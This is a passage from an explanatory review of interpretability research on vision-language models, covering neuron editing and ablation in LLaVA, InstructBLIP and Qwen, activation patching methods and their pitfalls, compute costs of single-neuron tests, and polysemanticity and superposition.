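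As written, the loss has no best edit size, because both of its parts change at a constant rate as Δw grows in the useful direction. If the first part falls faster than the penalty rises, the loss keeps falling for as long as training continues. The researchers usually ran 1,000 steps, and the number of steps and the learning rate together limit how far the weights move.

The toy neuron that promoted "horse" shows what such an edit does. Adding (−1.5, −0.5, 1) to its output weights makes it promote "boat":

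| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Output weights | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Logit of "horse" | 7 | 0 |
| Logit of "boat" | −1 | 6 |

The neuron still detects the same visual feature, and only the word it produces has changed.

The edits worked in the published examples. LLaVA's caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". When the new word was "clock", InstructBLIP wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree", so it was evidently still using information about a sleeping animal. LLaVA instead described the clock as "sitting on a tree stump", perhaps because the new word influenced the words after it.

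To test whether an edit carries over to other pictures, the researchers used a photograph of a bird on a beach to change "bird" to "horse" in LLaVA. The edited model then described a photograph of a pigeon in a puddle as "a horse in a pond", but its caption for a river with a waterfall stayed the same. An edit from "bird" to "cat" also carried over to the pigeon and didn't change the river caption. The neurons are therefore involved in more than one bird caption, though two extra photographs are a very small test.

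The river caption is weak evidence that the edit was precise, because the original model would not have written "bird" there anyway. Harder tests would include a picture of a bat or an aeroplane, and a text-only question whose answer is "bird". If the edited model also answered "horse" to the text question, the edit would have changed how the model writes the word, whether the information came from an image or from text. Asking whether the animal in the photograph has feathers would test whether the model still recognises a bird.

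Other examples show side effects. Replacing "rock" with "tower" produced "a towering tower towering over him", and replacing it with "bear" produced "a large bear bear nearby". The edited neurons apparently stay active after the model has written the new word and promote it again. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they can only replace one token with another, which excludes many words.

They also don't try the same edit on other neurons. Minimizing the loss would make the new word more likely by editing any neuron that is strongly active just before the noun, even one that originally had nothing to do with cats, so the changed word is weak evidence that the chosen neurons produced the original one. The choice of neurons probably still matters for keeping the edit limited, because an unrelated neuron might be active in many other captions too.

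### HONES and the top 1 percent

Wang and colleagues tested more pictures and compared several rankings in *From Heads to Neurons* (2026). They used their method, HONES, to look for neurons that matter for a whole task. Their data were 12,000 COCO photographs annotated for captioning, question answering, reading text in the picture and matching pictures to captions. They used 7,000 to find the neurons, 2,000 for tuning and 3,000 for testing.

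HONES first tests how important each attention head is by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how far the task score falls. Wang and colleagues use this average instead of zero because it creates fewer abnormal activations. They keep the 30 most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 25 most important in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The method then calculates each neuron's direct contribution at the last position, as Pan and colleagues do, but for a whole human caption. It combines the caption's word vectors into one target vector, giving rarer words more weight. Finally, it disrupts each important head again and records how much the neuron's contribution drops:

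I = Σ_h s_h × average of max(0, c − c_h)

In this formula, c is the neuron's normal contribution, c_h is its contribution with head h disrupted, and s_h is that head's share of the total importance. Suppose a neuron normally contributes 0.8, but contributes 0.3 with head A disrupted and 0.9 with head B disrupted. If A has a share of 0.6 and B has 0.4, the neuron's importance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, where the increase from disrupting B counts as zero. A neuron that contributes 2.0 whichever head is disrupted has an importance of zero, so HONES filters out neurons that promote caption words regardless of the attention heads' output.

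The disadvantage is that a head cannot affect neurons in earlier layers, so those neurons lose part of their score however useful they are. This adds to the direct score's bias towards neurons in later layers, where the neurons that HONES selects for captioning are indeed more concentrated.

Wang and colleagues switched off the top 1 percent of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA and 5,300 in Qwen. The captions' BLEU-4 score, which counts sequences of one to four words that match human captions, fell from 0.1285 to 0.1031 in LLaVA and from 0.2240 to 0.1684 in Qwen. The table gives the relative losses for HONES and other ways of choosing 1 percent of neurons.

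| Neurons switched off | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 19.8% | 24.8% | 26.0% |
| HONES with random heads | 10.0% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| HONES without heads | 6.2% | 10.5% | – |
| Most often active | 8.7% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Highest mean activation | 11.9% | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Least predictable on-off pattern | 12.2% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Random neurons | 2.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

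HONES causes the most damage in all three models. Disrupting the neurons with the highest mean activation causes roughly half as much damage or less. But disrupting random heads gives 18.0 percent in Qwen, so much of the effect there doesn't depend on finding the right heads.

Wang and colleagues compared HONES with gradient-based and patching methods only on question answering. In LLaVA, accuracy fell by 27.3 percent with HONES, 20.8 percent with a gradient-based ranking and 7.4 percent with plain direct contributions. In Qwen, the figures were 36.5, 24.5 and 9.8 percent. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, the direct score beat the gradient score at finding neurons with fitting decoded tokens. The two studies used different gradient formulas and tasks, but a neuron whose decoded tokens fit isn't necessarily one the model depends on.

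Some of the published text-reading figures need checking because three of the rival rankings have exactly the same losses in LLaVA and Qwen, which suggests a copying error. The captioning figures don't have this problem.

Switching off LLaVA neurons that were in the top 1 percent for captioning and for no other task mainly hurt captioning. BLEU-4 fell by 6.2 percent, while question answering lost 0.5 percent and the other two tasks improved slightly. Switching off neurons that captioning shared with question answering and text reading lowered BLEU-4 more, by 14.3 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons caused no loss.

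Much of this shared group's importance came from the choice of photographs, all of which had annotations of visible writing. When the researchers covered the writing, the loss from switching off the group fell to 4.4 percent, while the loss from switching off neurons shared only with question answering rose from 5.0 to 11.0 percent. The neurons that matter for captioning therefore depend on what the pictures contain.

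In one example, the caption-only neurons mainly promoted words such as "The", "In" and "main", while the shared group promoted "boats", "dock" and "lake". If this is typical, some neurons critical for captions help with the sentence's form rather than its content.

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve captions by multiplying the activations of the most important shared group of neurons by learned factors. BLEU-4 rose from 0.1285 to 0.1407 in LLaVA and from 0.2240 to 0.2335 in Qwen. Learning factors for random neurons lowered the scores slightly, to 0.1260 and 0.2210, and doubling the selected neurons' activations raised them only to 0.1290 and 0.2280. On Flickr30k, a different set of captioned photographs, relearning the factors raised BLEU-4 from 0.097 to 0.106 in LLaVA and from 0.163 to 0.169 in Qwen. The gains are consistent but small, and they could come from wording closer to the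 human captions, without any better recognition of what is in the images.

### Why 80 percent and 20 percent are not comparable

The 80 percent drop in GPT-J and the roughly 20 percent drop in LLaVA measure different things, so they don't show that neurons matter four times as much in GPT-J. The first is a drop in the probability of one word, which GPT-J itself had chosen. The second is a drop in BLEU-4, which measures the overlap between whole captions and human ones. If the probability of "horse" falls from 60 to 12 percent because "pony" takes over, that counts as an 80 percent loss, although the caption is still nearly right. BLEU-4 can fall because the model rearranges a sentence, even if it names every object correctly.

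Schwettmann and colleagues chose a new set of neurons for each picture and tested it on that picture, whereas Wang and colleagues chose one set for captioning as a whole and tested it on new pictures. Changing neurons chosen for the word "dog" in a particular photograph should disrupt that word more than changing a general set would.

### Five neurons that stop all output

In a 2026 workshop study, Lu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model useless. They ranked neurons using 300 pictures from each of ten categories, including dogs, cars and cups, then switched them off from the top of the list until the output collapsed. They tested the effect on 100 more pictures per category.

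Removing five neurons was enough to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B from writing captions. Three are in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from 0, and removing the same five had this effect in all ten categories. For dogs, perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to a text, rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. The paper describes the output as end-of-text markers in one place and repeated characters in another. The model also failed when given text without a picture.

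The paper's headline figure is four, not five, but those four are coordinates of the feed-forward layer's final output, not neurons as Schwettmann and colleagues or Pan and colleagues use the term.

Losing a word from a caption when neurons are removed is not enough to show that those neurons have anything to do with the concept. Removing the five neurons while LLaVA describes a dog eliminates the word "dog", and removing five random neurons does almost nothing. The five would therefore pass a simple ablation test for "dog neurons", but they would also pass the same test for "car" and "cup".

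A likely explanation is that LLaVA's five neurons maintain something that all later processing depends on. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes such a mechanism in the text model Qwen3-4B, where the feed-forward and normalisation weights of one layer create a huge activation at the first token, which the residual stream carries through the later layers. Nobody has tested whether these neurons do the same in LLaVA. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a similar sensitivity in the text-only model BERT. Disabling a few unusual dimensions, less than 0.001 percent of the weights, badly damaged the model, while disabling the same number of ordinary ones had almost no effect.

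InstructBLIP was much more robust than LLaVA, collapsing only after it lost between 1,200 neurons (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains). Part of the difference may come from how Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons. They ranked LLaVA's by activation size alone, which is well suited to finding a few extremely active neurons, and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient.

For nine of the ten categories, InstructBLIP's threshold was at most 3,100 neurons, or 0.9 percent of the total, so removing 1 percent of a model's neurons can be enough to destroy its language. This doesn't seem to have happened in the HONES experiments, where most of the BLEU-4 score survived, but a partial loss of fluency could explain some of the drop in score.

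Damage to the visual side leaves a model able to write fluently but about the wrong thing, because it has lost visual information, whereas a model that writes nothing has lost a more basic ability. When Lu and colleagues switched off 17 to 30 percent of LLaVA's image encoder, the captions stopped matching the pictures, but perplexity rose no more than about fourfold. Shanbhag and colleagues saw a similar pattern in PaliGemma after removing attention heads that process the image. With 50 heads removed, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases. When answering questions, the model more often named a common object instead of the one in the picture.

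### Controls for a concept-specific role

To show that a group of neurons is responsible for "horse", removing it should make "horse" less likely while the model continues to name dogs and boats correctly. The rest of the caption should remain fluent. Removing other neurons with the same activation size, in the same layers and at the same positions, should do much less damage to the word. The effect should also appear in pictures that played no part in selecting the neurons. The existing experiments meet these conditions only in part:

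| Control | GPT-J ablation | Noise in LLaVA | HONES | Five neurons in LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons do little | Yes | Yes, in examples | Yes | Yes |
| Equally active neurons do less | No test | No test | Partial test | No test |
| Language stays fluent | Mostly, in examples | Sometimes | No separate test | No |
| Other nouns stay intact | No test | Mixed, in examples | Tests other tasks, not nouns | No |
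| Effect holds for new pictures | No test | No test | Yes | Yes |

The October 2026 study of audio models came closer, because it compared the loss for one attribute, such as emotion, with the loss for others. A similar study of captions could select neurons for "horse", "dog" and "boat" separately, remove each group in turn, and measure all three words on new pictures of all three things. If removing each group mainly affected its own word, that would be good evidence that the group has a specific role. Mean ablation would keep neurons that promote a word on every picture from contributing to the result.

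### How later layers can hide a neuron's role

Ablation can also make a neuron look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for the loss, as Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP.

Removing a neuron can lower a word's logit by less than the neuron added, because later neurons may then subtract less. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the logit of "horse", neuron B adds 2, and a later neuron subtracts half of their combined output, leaving 2.5. Without A, the later neuron subtracts only 1 from B's 2, leaving 1. Removing A therefore lowers the logit by 1.5, although A contributed 3. Later neurons of this kind probably exist, since Gerstner and Schütze found that late gated neurons tend to remove the direction they detect.

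Normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 4 in the direction of "horse", half of it from A, and a component of 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so normalisation scales the "horse" component to 0.8. Without A, the components are 2 and 3, the length is about 3.6, and the normalised "horse" component is 0.55. Removing A therefore halves the original component but reduces the normalised one by only 31 percent.

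When several parts of a model write the same information, that information can survive the removal of one part even if the others don't change in response. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a text model with few nonzero weights. Two attention layers wrote to the same channel of the residual stream, and the researchers suspected that the second only amplified the first. They could leave out the second layer's contribution to the channel if they scaled up the first layer's.

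The network's ability to compensate for removed neurons is probably limited. As Lu and colleagues removed the first four neurons from LLaVA, its captions matched the pictures less and less well, but perplexity stayed stable until they removed the fifth. They suggest that the accumulated errors then exceeded the network's ability to correct itself, but they did not measure any correction. The fifth neuron may instead have been more important than the others.

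These effects make it hard to draw conclusions from removing a single neuron. If the caption stays the same, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its removal. A researcher can test this by removing the neuron while holding later components at activations copied from a normal run. In the example with A and B, the logit would then fall by 3 instead of 1.5.

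## What activation patching shows about the route from image to word

Activation patching copies a neuron's activation from a run on one picture into a run on another. The model produces the copied value itself, unlike the zero used in ablation. Researchers use the method to find which parts of a model carry the difference between two pictures, and in which layers.

### A horse picture and a cow picture

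A researcher can give a captioning model a photograph of a horse in a field and, in a separate run, an edited copy with a cow in the horse's place. Each picture is followed by the words "A picture of a". The researcher stores the activations from the horse run, then repeats the cow run, replacing one neuron's activations at the image tokens with those from the horse run. The model recomputes everything after that point. If "horse" becomes more likely, the copied activations carry information that favours that word.

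The logits in this example are invented:

| Run | Logit of "horse" | Logit of "cow" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse picture | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cow picture | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Cow picture, neuron copied from the horse run | 2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| Horse picture, neuron copied from the cow run | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The restoration score is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the copy closes:

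score = (patched − cow) / (horse − cow) = (−1.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.2

A score of 0 means that copying had no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model's output favors "horse" as strongly as it does for the real horse picture. A single neuron would probably score far below 0.2, since GPT-J's highest published attribution score, 0.0214, is about 0.3 percent of a gap of 7.

A neuron that promotes "horse" on every picture has the same activation in both runs, so it scores 0. The words before the noun are also the same in both runs, so they can't cause the difference. At the last position, though, patching can't distinguish a neuron that responds to the picture from one that responds to the likely next word.

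### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying the activation from the horse run into the cow run tests sufficiency, or whether the activation is enough to produce "horse" when everything else comes from the cow picture. Copying the cow value into the horse run tests necessity, or whether the model needs the horse value to write "horse". In the table, patching the neuron closes 20 percent of the gap in the sufficiency test but opens only 4 percent of it in the necessity test.

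The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose two neurons feed a later neuron that promotes "horse", and the researcher copies only one of them:

| What the later neuron needs | Horse value copied into the cow run | Cow value copied into the horse run |
|---|---|---|
| Either input | "Horse" returns | No change |
| Both inputs | No change | "Horse" disappears |

Whether patching a neuron is sufficient also depends on the rest of the picture. The cow run already contains an animal, four legs and a field, so patching a neuron that only distinguishes horses from cows could restore "horse" there but fail to produce the word when the picture shows a kitchen.

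### How noise, metrics and positions change the result

Many researchers add random noise to the first picture, instead of using a second one, until the model gets the answer wrong, then restore activations from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches in text models. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" or replaced the name with "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, the effect of feed-forward layers peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was much weaker with swapped names.

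They think this happens because noise can give the model inputs it never receives in normal use, which may break the mechanism under study. In one task, noise made an attention head look harmful although earlier work had found it helpful. They recommend swapping inputs instead. However, noise doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated an effect is, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the more concentrated result.

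The score also depends on the metric. If "horse" and "cow" are the only candidates, the probability of "horse" in the example is 0.98 for the horse picture, 0.05 for the cow picture and 0.17 after patching. A score based on probability is 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the logit difference. The gap between the two scores is larger for a neuron that works against "horse". If copying its activation moves the logit difference from −3 to −5, the score is −0.29 by logit difference but only −0.04 by probability, because a probability of 0.05 has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss harmful components in practice, and they prefer the logit difference.

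Activation patching has a problem specific to pictures, which is that the animal may be in a different place in each one. Copying activations at image token 119 makes sense only if both pictures show the animal there. Otherwise, the researcher may copy activations from the horse's head into a patch of grass. Copying a neuron's activations at every image token avoids most of this problem, but then the result doesn't show which part of the picture mattered.

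### Tracing from 2023 to 2025

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) introduced what they describe as the first tool for causal tracing, another name for activation patching, in a vision-language model. They studied BLIP, an older design in which a question encoder reads the image through separate attention layers and a decoder then writes the answer. They added noise to all 577 image vectors and asked about colours, such as a cow's. Restoring one token's state at one layer helped mainly in the question encoder's last layer and the decoder's last three.

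The researchers suggested that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers may override what earlier layers contribute. The test also favours late layers, because after they restore a state in an early layer, every later layer of the question encoder receives the noisy image again and can overwrite the restored state.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with matched pictures, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass, and had the model choose between two answers. In both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise highlighted only the last feed-forward layer, while matched pictures highlighted early and middle layers. In BLIP, pairs made with an image editor gave a similar pattern to pairs of real photographs. The concentration in the last layers that Palit and colleagues found is therefore probably due largely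 to the noise.

Golovanevsky and colleagues copied activations at text tokens, mainly the correct answer in the question and the marker that opens the model's reply. Their result concerns feed-forward layers that act after attention has moved information out of the image tokens, so it can't show what GPT-J's horse neuron does at an image token.

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) left the image unchanged and altered the question. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal". They then restored activations from the original run and measured the probability of "Seattle". In LLaVA-7B, the feed-forward layers with the largest effect were layers 1–4. The researchers also tested the text model that LLaVA-7B was built from,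 using text versions of the questions. There, the largest effect was in layers 4–7, and they had to restore five layers at a time to see a significant effect.

They also edited these early layers. They changed the output matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the layer's input at the end of a phrase such as "this building" produces a vector optimised for the right answer. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when the question was rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 points. Editing middle or late layers worked less well.

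The edits show that an early layer can control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the layer turns image features into words, because the picture was the same in both tracing runs. The copied activations restored the phrase "this building", which directs the model to the picture, so they did not have to contain anything about how the Space Needle looks.

### Whole feed-forward layers at different tokens

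In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the tracing experiment most directly relevant to feed-forward layers. They added noise to 500 COCO photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a particular object was present. They then restored the output of either the attention or the feed-forward part of one layer, at one kind of token, and measured how far the probability of "yes" recovered.

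The feed-forward outputs mattered in early layers at the object's image tokens, in middle layers at the object's name in the question, and in deep layers at the last position. Attention at the last position had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and its weight on the object's tokens rose sharply around layer 15.

This fits the gradient and direct scores, which suggested that early neurons at image tokens and late neurons at the last position have different roles. But a captioning prompt doesn't name the object, so the middle stage may not exist in captioning. Since the correct answer is "yes" whether the picture shows a horse or a bus, the experiment can't identify the layers that select a particular noun. It also used noise, so repeating it with matched pictures could change the pattern.

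### Information spread over many image tokens

Models sometimes call a blue banana yellow. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied such cases with pairs of pictures that differ in an object's colour. They ran the model on the blue banana and, at one middle layer, replaced its hidden states (the residual stream vectors) with those from a run on a yellow banana. They counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow", using 100 examples for each of nine models:

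| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only | Share kept by image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 77% | 1% | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60% | 58% | 0% | 97% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% | 99% |
| Janus-Pro | 82% | 83% | 0% | 101% |
| InternVL2-8B | 63% | 51% | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 57% | 0% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73% | 73% | 0% | 100% |
| InternVL2-26B | 72% | 72% | 2% | 100% |
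| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 84% | 0% | 100% |

Copying the activations at only the last position changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1 percent of cases and left 90 to 98 percent of answers unchanged. The researchers conclude that the method usually used on text models fails here because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

The first column is best read as an upper limit. If every position at one layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the later layers receive only that run's activations, so the model must begin its answer as it would for the yellow banana. The figures are below 100 percent because the model sometimes said "yellow" already or gave a third answer. Comparing the image-token results with this limit shows how much of the effect the image tokens produce alone.

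In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the image tokens falls 25 points short of the ceiling, yet copying the text tokens alone has no effect. The text tokens probably already hold some information about the colour. If they still carry "blue" when the image tokens carry "yellow", the two conflict, and copying either group alone will underestimate that group's contribution.

The failure at the last position applies only to the layers tested, which included layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In the last layer, copying that position would have to change the answer, because the model predicts the next word from it alone. A null result at "of" in a middle layer is therefore not evidence about caption neurons at the same position ten layers later.

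The flips also don't prove that prior knowledge has overridden the picture, because yellow is both the usual colour of a banana and the colour in the picture that supplied the copied states. The researchers base their case for a failure of arbitration on other evidence, mainly that the model encoded the colour about as strongly when it got it wrong as when it got it right.

### Two routes in Qwen3-VL-4B

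Information can reach the last position straight from the image tokens, or pass through the words of the question first. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found both routes in Qwen3-VL-4B. They used pairs of pictures with the same question and different answers. In one experiment, they copied the question tokens' hidden states from the second picture at every layer and left the image tokens alone, so the two groups carried conflicting information. The table shows how often the model followed the question tokens:

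| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Saying how two objects are placed | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Saying where one object is | 0% | 89.9% |

Of these tasks, naming an object is the closest to captioning. For photographs, the researchers began the model's reply with "It is a", so the next word was the noun. The model took that noun almost entirely from the image tokens. Versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters did the same, although each test with photographs had fewer than 80 pairs. If captioning works the same way, the neurons that produce the first noun should be at the image tokens or at the last position, where other researchers have looked for them.

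But the prompt can change the route. When the question listed the possible answers, the question tokens mattered for naming objects too. A long caption might have a similar effect, because the words already written can also collect information from the picture.

The researchers then replaced the picture with random noise and gave the question tokens the hidden states from the real picture. The model still correctly named 81.9 percent of the objects in photographs and all the drawn shapes. So the question tokens contained the object's identity, although the model had not used it when the image tokens indicated a different object. Stopping the last position from attending to the image tokens did not reduce accuracy either; on photographs, it rose by 1.4 points.

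Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can reveal what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does. The same caution applies to removing caption neurons. If the model still produces the word "horse" without them, it may have switched to a route it would not otherwise have used.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was less flexible. Stopping its question tokens from attending to the image reduced its accuracy at naming drawn shapes from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same as without a picture. Yet patching suggested that LLaVA, too, normally names objects directly from the image tokens. One possible explanation is that the question tokens need some visual information to specify what the last position should retrieve, even if they don't carry the answer.

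Their results also show how the metric matters. When the model had to say where a shape was, with the picture replaced by noise, the restoration score was 0.08 but accuracy was 100 percent. The model almost always preferred "center", which was not an allowed answer, so the correct word's probability stayed low even though that word always ranked first among the four allowed answers. Captions have no list of allowed answers, so a patch that changes "horse" to "pony" could be scored as a failure in the same way.

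### Choosing between the picture and prior knowledge

Even if a neuron promotes "blue" because the picture shows a blue banana, later layers may promote "yellow". *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the layers that resolve this conflict in six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The researchers kept the picture and question the same and changed only the instruction, which told the model either to consider only the image or to ignore it.

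The original models followed both instructions on the same example only 14.7 percent of the time, too rarely for patching. Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples raised this to 52.7 percent. The researchers then copied the attention outputs at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In all six models, this changed the answer when done in a band of middle to upper layers. The widest band, in Qwen3.5-4B, covered layers 10 to 21.

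A single learned direction in the residual stream also separates the two instructions. Setting the original models' position along this direction, without any instruction, raised the success rate from 14.7 to 37.7 percent. Using a random direction instead gave a success rate of 5.9 percent.

These experiments keep the picture the same, so they show where the model applies the instruction but not where it gets the colour. They also don't show whether feed-forward neurons take part, because the researchers copied only attention outputs. The researchers found these layers in fine-tuned models, but the learned direction also worked in the original models, which suggests that something similar exists there.

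A neuron's effect on a caption may therefore depend on how expected the object is in the scene. Copying a horse neuron's activations into a picture of an empty stable could have a larger effect than copying them into a picture of a bathroom, because prior knowledge already makes "horse" more likely in the stable.

### From layers to single neurons

All of these studies copy whole layers' outputs, hidden states at groups of tokens, or attention outputs. A feed-forward layer in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 11,008 neurons, so restoring its output can't show how many of them matter. Most of the studies also use short answers to questions. Salazar and colleagues list captioning and the feed-forward components behind each route as open problems.

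Two other studies come closer. Nikankin and colleagues scored individual neurons, but not on captions. Sato and Takagi used captions, but added noise to their selected neurons instead of copying activations from an edited picture.

A direct test could start with GPT-J's horse neuron, L14.u2019. The researcher would take perhaps 100 photographs of horses and make an edited copy of each, with a cow of similar size in the horse's place. They would keep only the pairs for which the model writes "horse" for one picture and "cow" for the other, then copy L14.u2019's activation at all 196 image tokens from each picture's run into the other's.

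Several comparisons would help to interpret the score:

- Copying other neurons from layer 14 whose activations change just as much between the two pictures would show whether the effect is specific to L14.u2019.
- Pairs of a dog and a boat would show whether the neuron affects other nouns. A horse neuron should do almost nothing there.
- Pairs of a horse and a donkey would help to distinguish a horse neuron from one for hoofed animals.
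- Letting the model finish the caption would show whether "a cow standing in a field" becomes "a horse standing in a field" or the whole sentence changes.

The same method can test a route through two neurons. Suppose copying neuron A's activation at the image tokens restores part of the preference for "horse" and makes neuron B more active at the last position. The researcher then repeats the copy while holding B at its value from the cow run. If the restoration disappears, A affects the word through B. If half of it remains, that half of A's effect takes another route.

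### The cost of testing every neuron

Testing L14.u2019 takes two extra runs per pair. Testing every neuron takes hundreds of thousands. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a data-centre GPU might sustain 100 trillion operations per second. On those assumptions, copying each neuron at all image tokens at once would cost about this much:

| Model | Neurons | Tokens per run | GPU-hours per pair, one direction |
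|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with BEIT | 458,752 | 200 | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 352,256 | 600 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, small picture | 530,432 | 90 | 2 |

Patching 100 pairs in both directions in GPT-J would take about 600 GPU-hours, or 25 days on one GPU. Reusing the layers before the copied neuron would save roughly half of that. This is feasible for a research group, though much more than the few GPU-days that Salazar and colleagues report for all their experiments. Testing each neuron separately at each image token would take 196 times as much compute, or about 600 GPU-hours for a single pair in one direction.

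A cheaper approach is to estimate every neuron's effect first and run the exact test only on the most promising ones. With D as the logit of "horse" minus the logit of "cow", the estimate for neuron k at one image token is

(a_k in the horse run − a_k in the cow run) × ∂D/∂a_k

where the gradient comes from the cow run. This is nearly the score that Schwettmann and colleagues used, except that it compares the neuron with its value for a cow instead of with zero. It needs one run on each picture and one backward pass. Testing the top 1,000 neurons exactly would then take GPT-J about 80 minutes for all 100 pairs in both directions. The estimate can miss neurons whose effect changes abruptly with activation, so the researcher should also test 1,000 random ones to see how often that happens.

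Numerical precision could be a greater obstacle to single-neuron tests than computing time. Researchers often run these models with 16-bit numbers, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers near 5 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding could hide an effect of 0.02 on a logit. The tests would need more precise arithmetic, which is slower.

With so many neurons, some will also appear to matter by chance. If one in 1,000 irrelevant neurons passes the test, it will produce about 460 false positives in GPT-J. Choosing neurons on half of the pairs and testing them on the other half would remove most of these.

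## Is a single neuron the right unit of explanation?

Removing or copying L14.u2019 by itself is informative only if the neuron has a function that someone can describe. Many researchers doubt that individual neurons have such functions. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

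The argument against using single neurons as the unit of explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Neurons therefore have to represent several concepts each, which makes them polysemantic, so a label such as "horse neuron" describes only part of what the neuron does.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model has to name horses, boats and churches. A horse activates only neuron 1, a boat activates only neuron 2, and a church activates both at 0.7. For each unit of activation, neuron 1 adds 1.2 to the logit of "horse" and 1 to the logit of "church". Neuron 2 adds 1.2 to "boat" and 1 to "church".

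| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "horse" | "boat" | "church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Church | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Horse and boat | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The model names each thing correctly when it appears alone. It represents churches as the direction (0.7, 0.7), halfway between the two neurons, so neither neuron represents churches by itself. A researcher who looked at the pictures that activate neuron 1 most would see horses and call it a horse neuron. But removing neuron 1 while the model captions a church would leave scores of 0.84 for "boat" and 0.7 for "church", so the model would write "boat".

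In the last row, a horse and a boat together produce the word "church", so sharing neurons works only if the two rarely appear in the same picture. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains how two neurons could represent as many as five concepts. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a small network only 30 neurons to represent 400 features.

A network with fewer neurons than concepts has to use some neurons for more than one concept. It is harder to tell whether a captioning model has to do this, because nobody knows how to count the concepts it represents. A model with too few neurons could also use broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. Cammarata reports this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) for versions of Inception v1 that he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car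 in the smaller versions, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. The first is that the model has enough dimensions to keep its concepts separate, but the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. If horses activate two neurons at (0.7, 0.7) and boats at (0.7, −0.7), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though two neurons are enough to represent two concepts without interference. The other two causes are concepts that the model doesn't represent as directions, and combinations that don't break down into separate features.

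### One neuron, three convincing labels

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 of the text model BERT were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described events, such as talks about a new football stadium. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each source suggests a clear but unrelated label for the same neuron.

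The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences from four collections of text. The annotators didn't know which groups were random.

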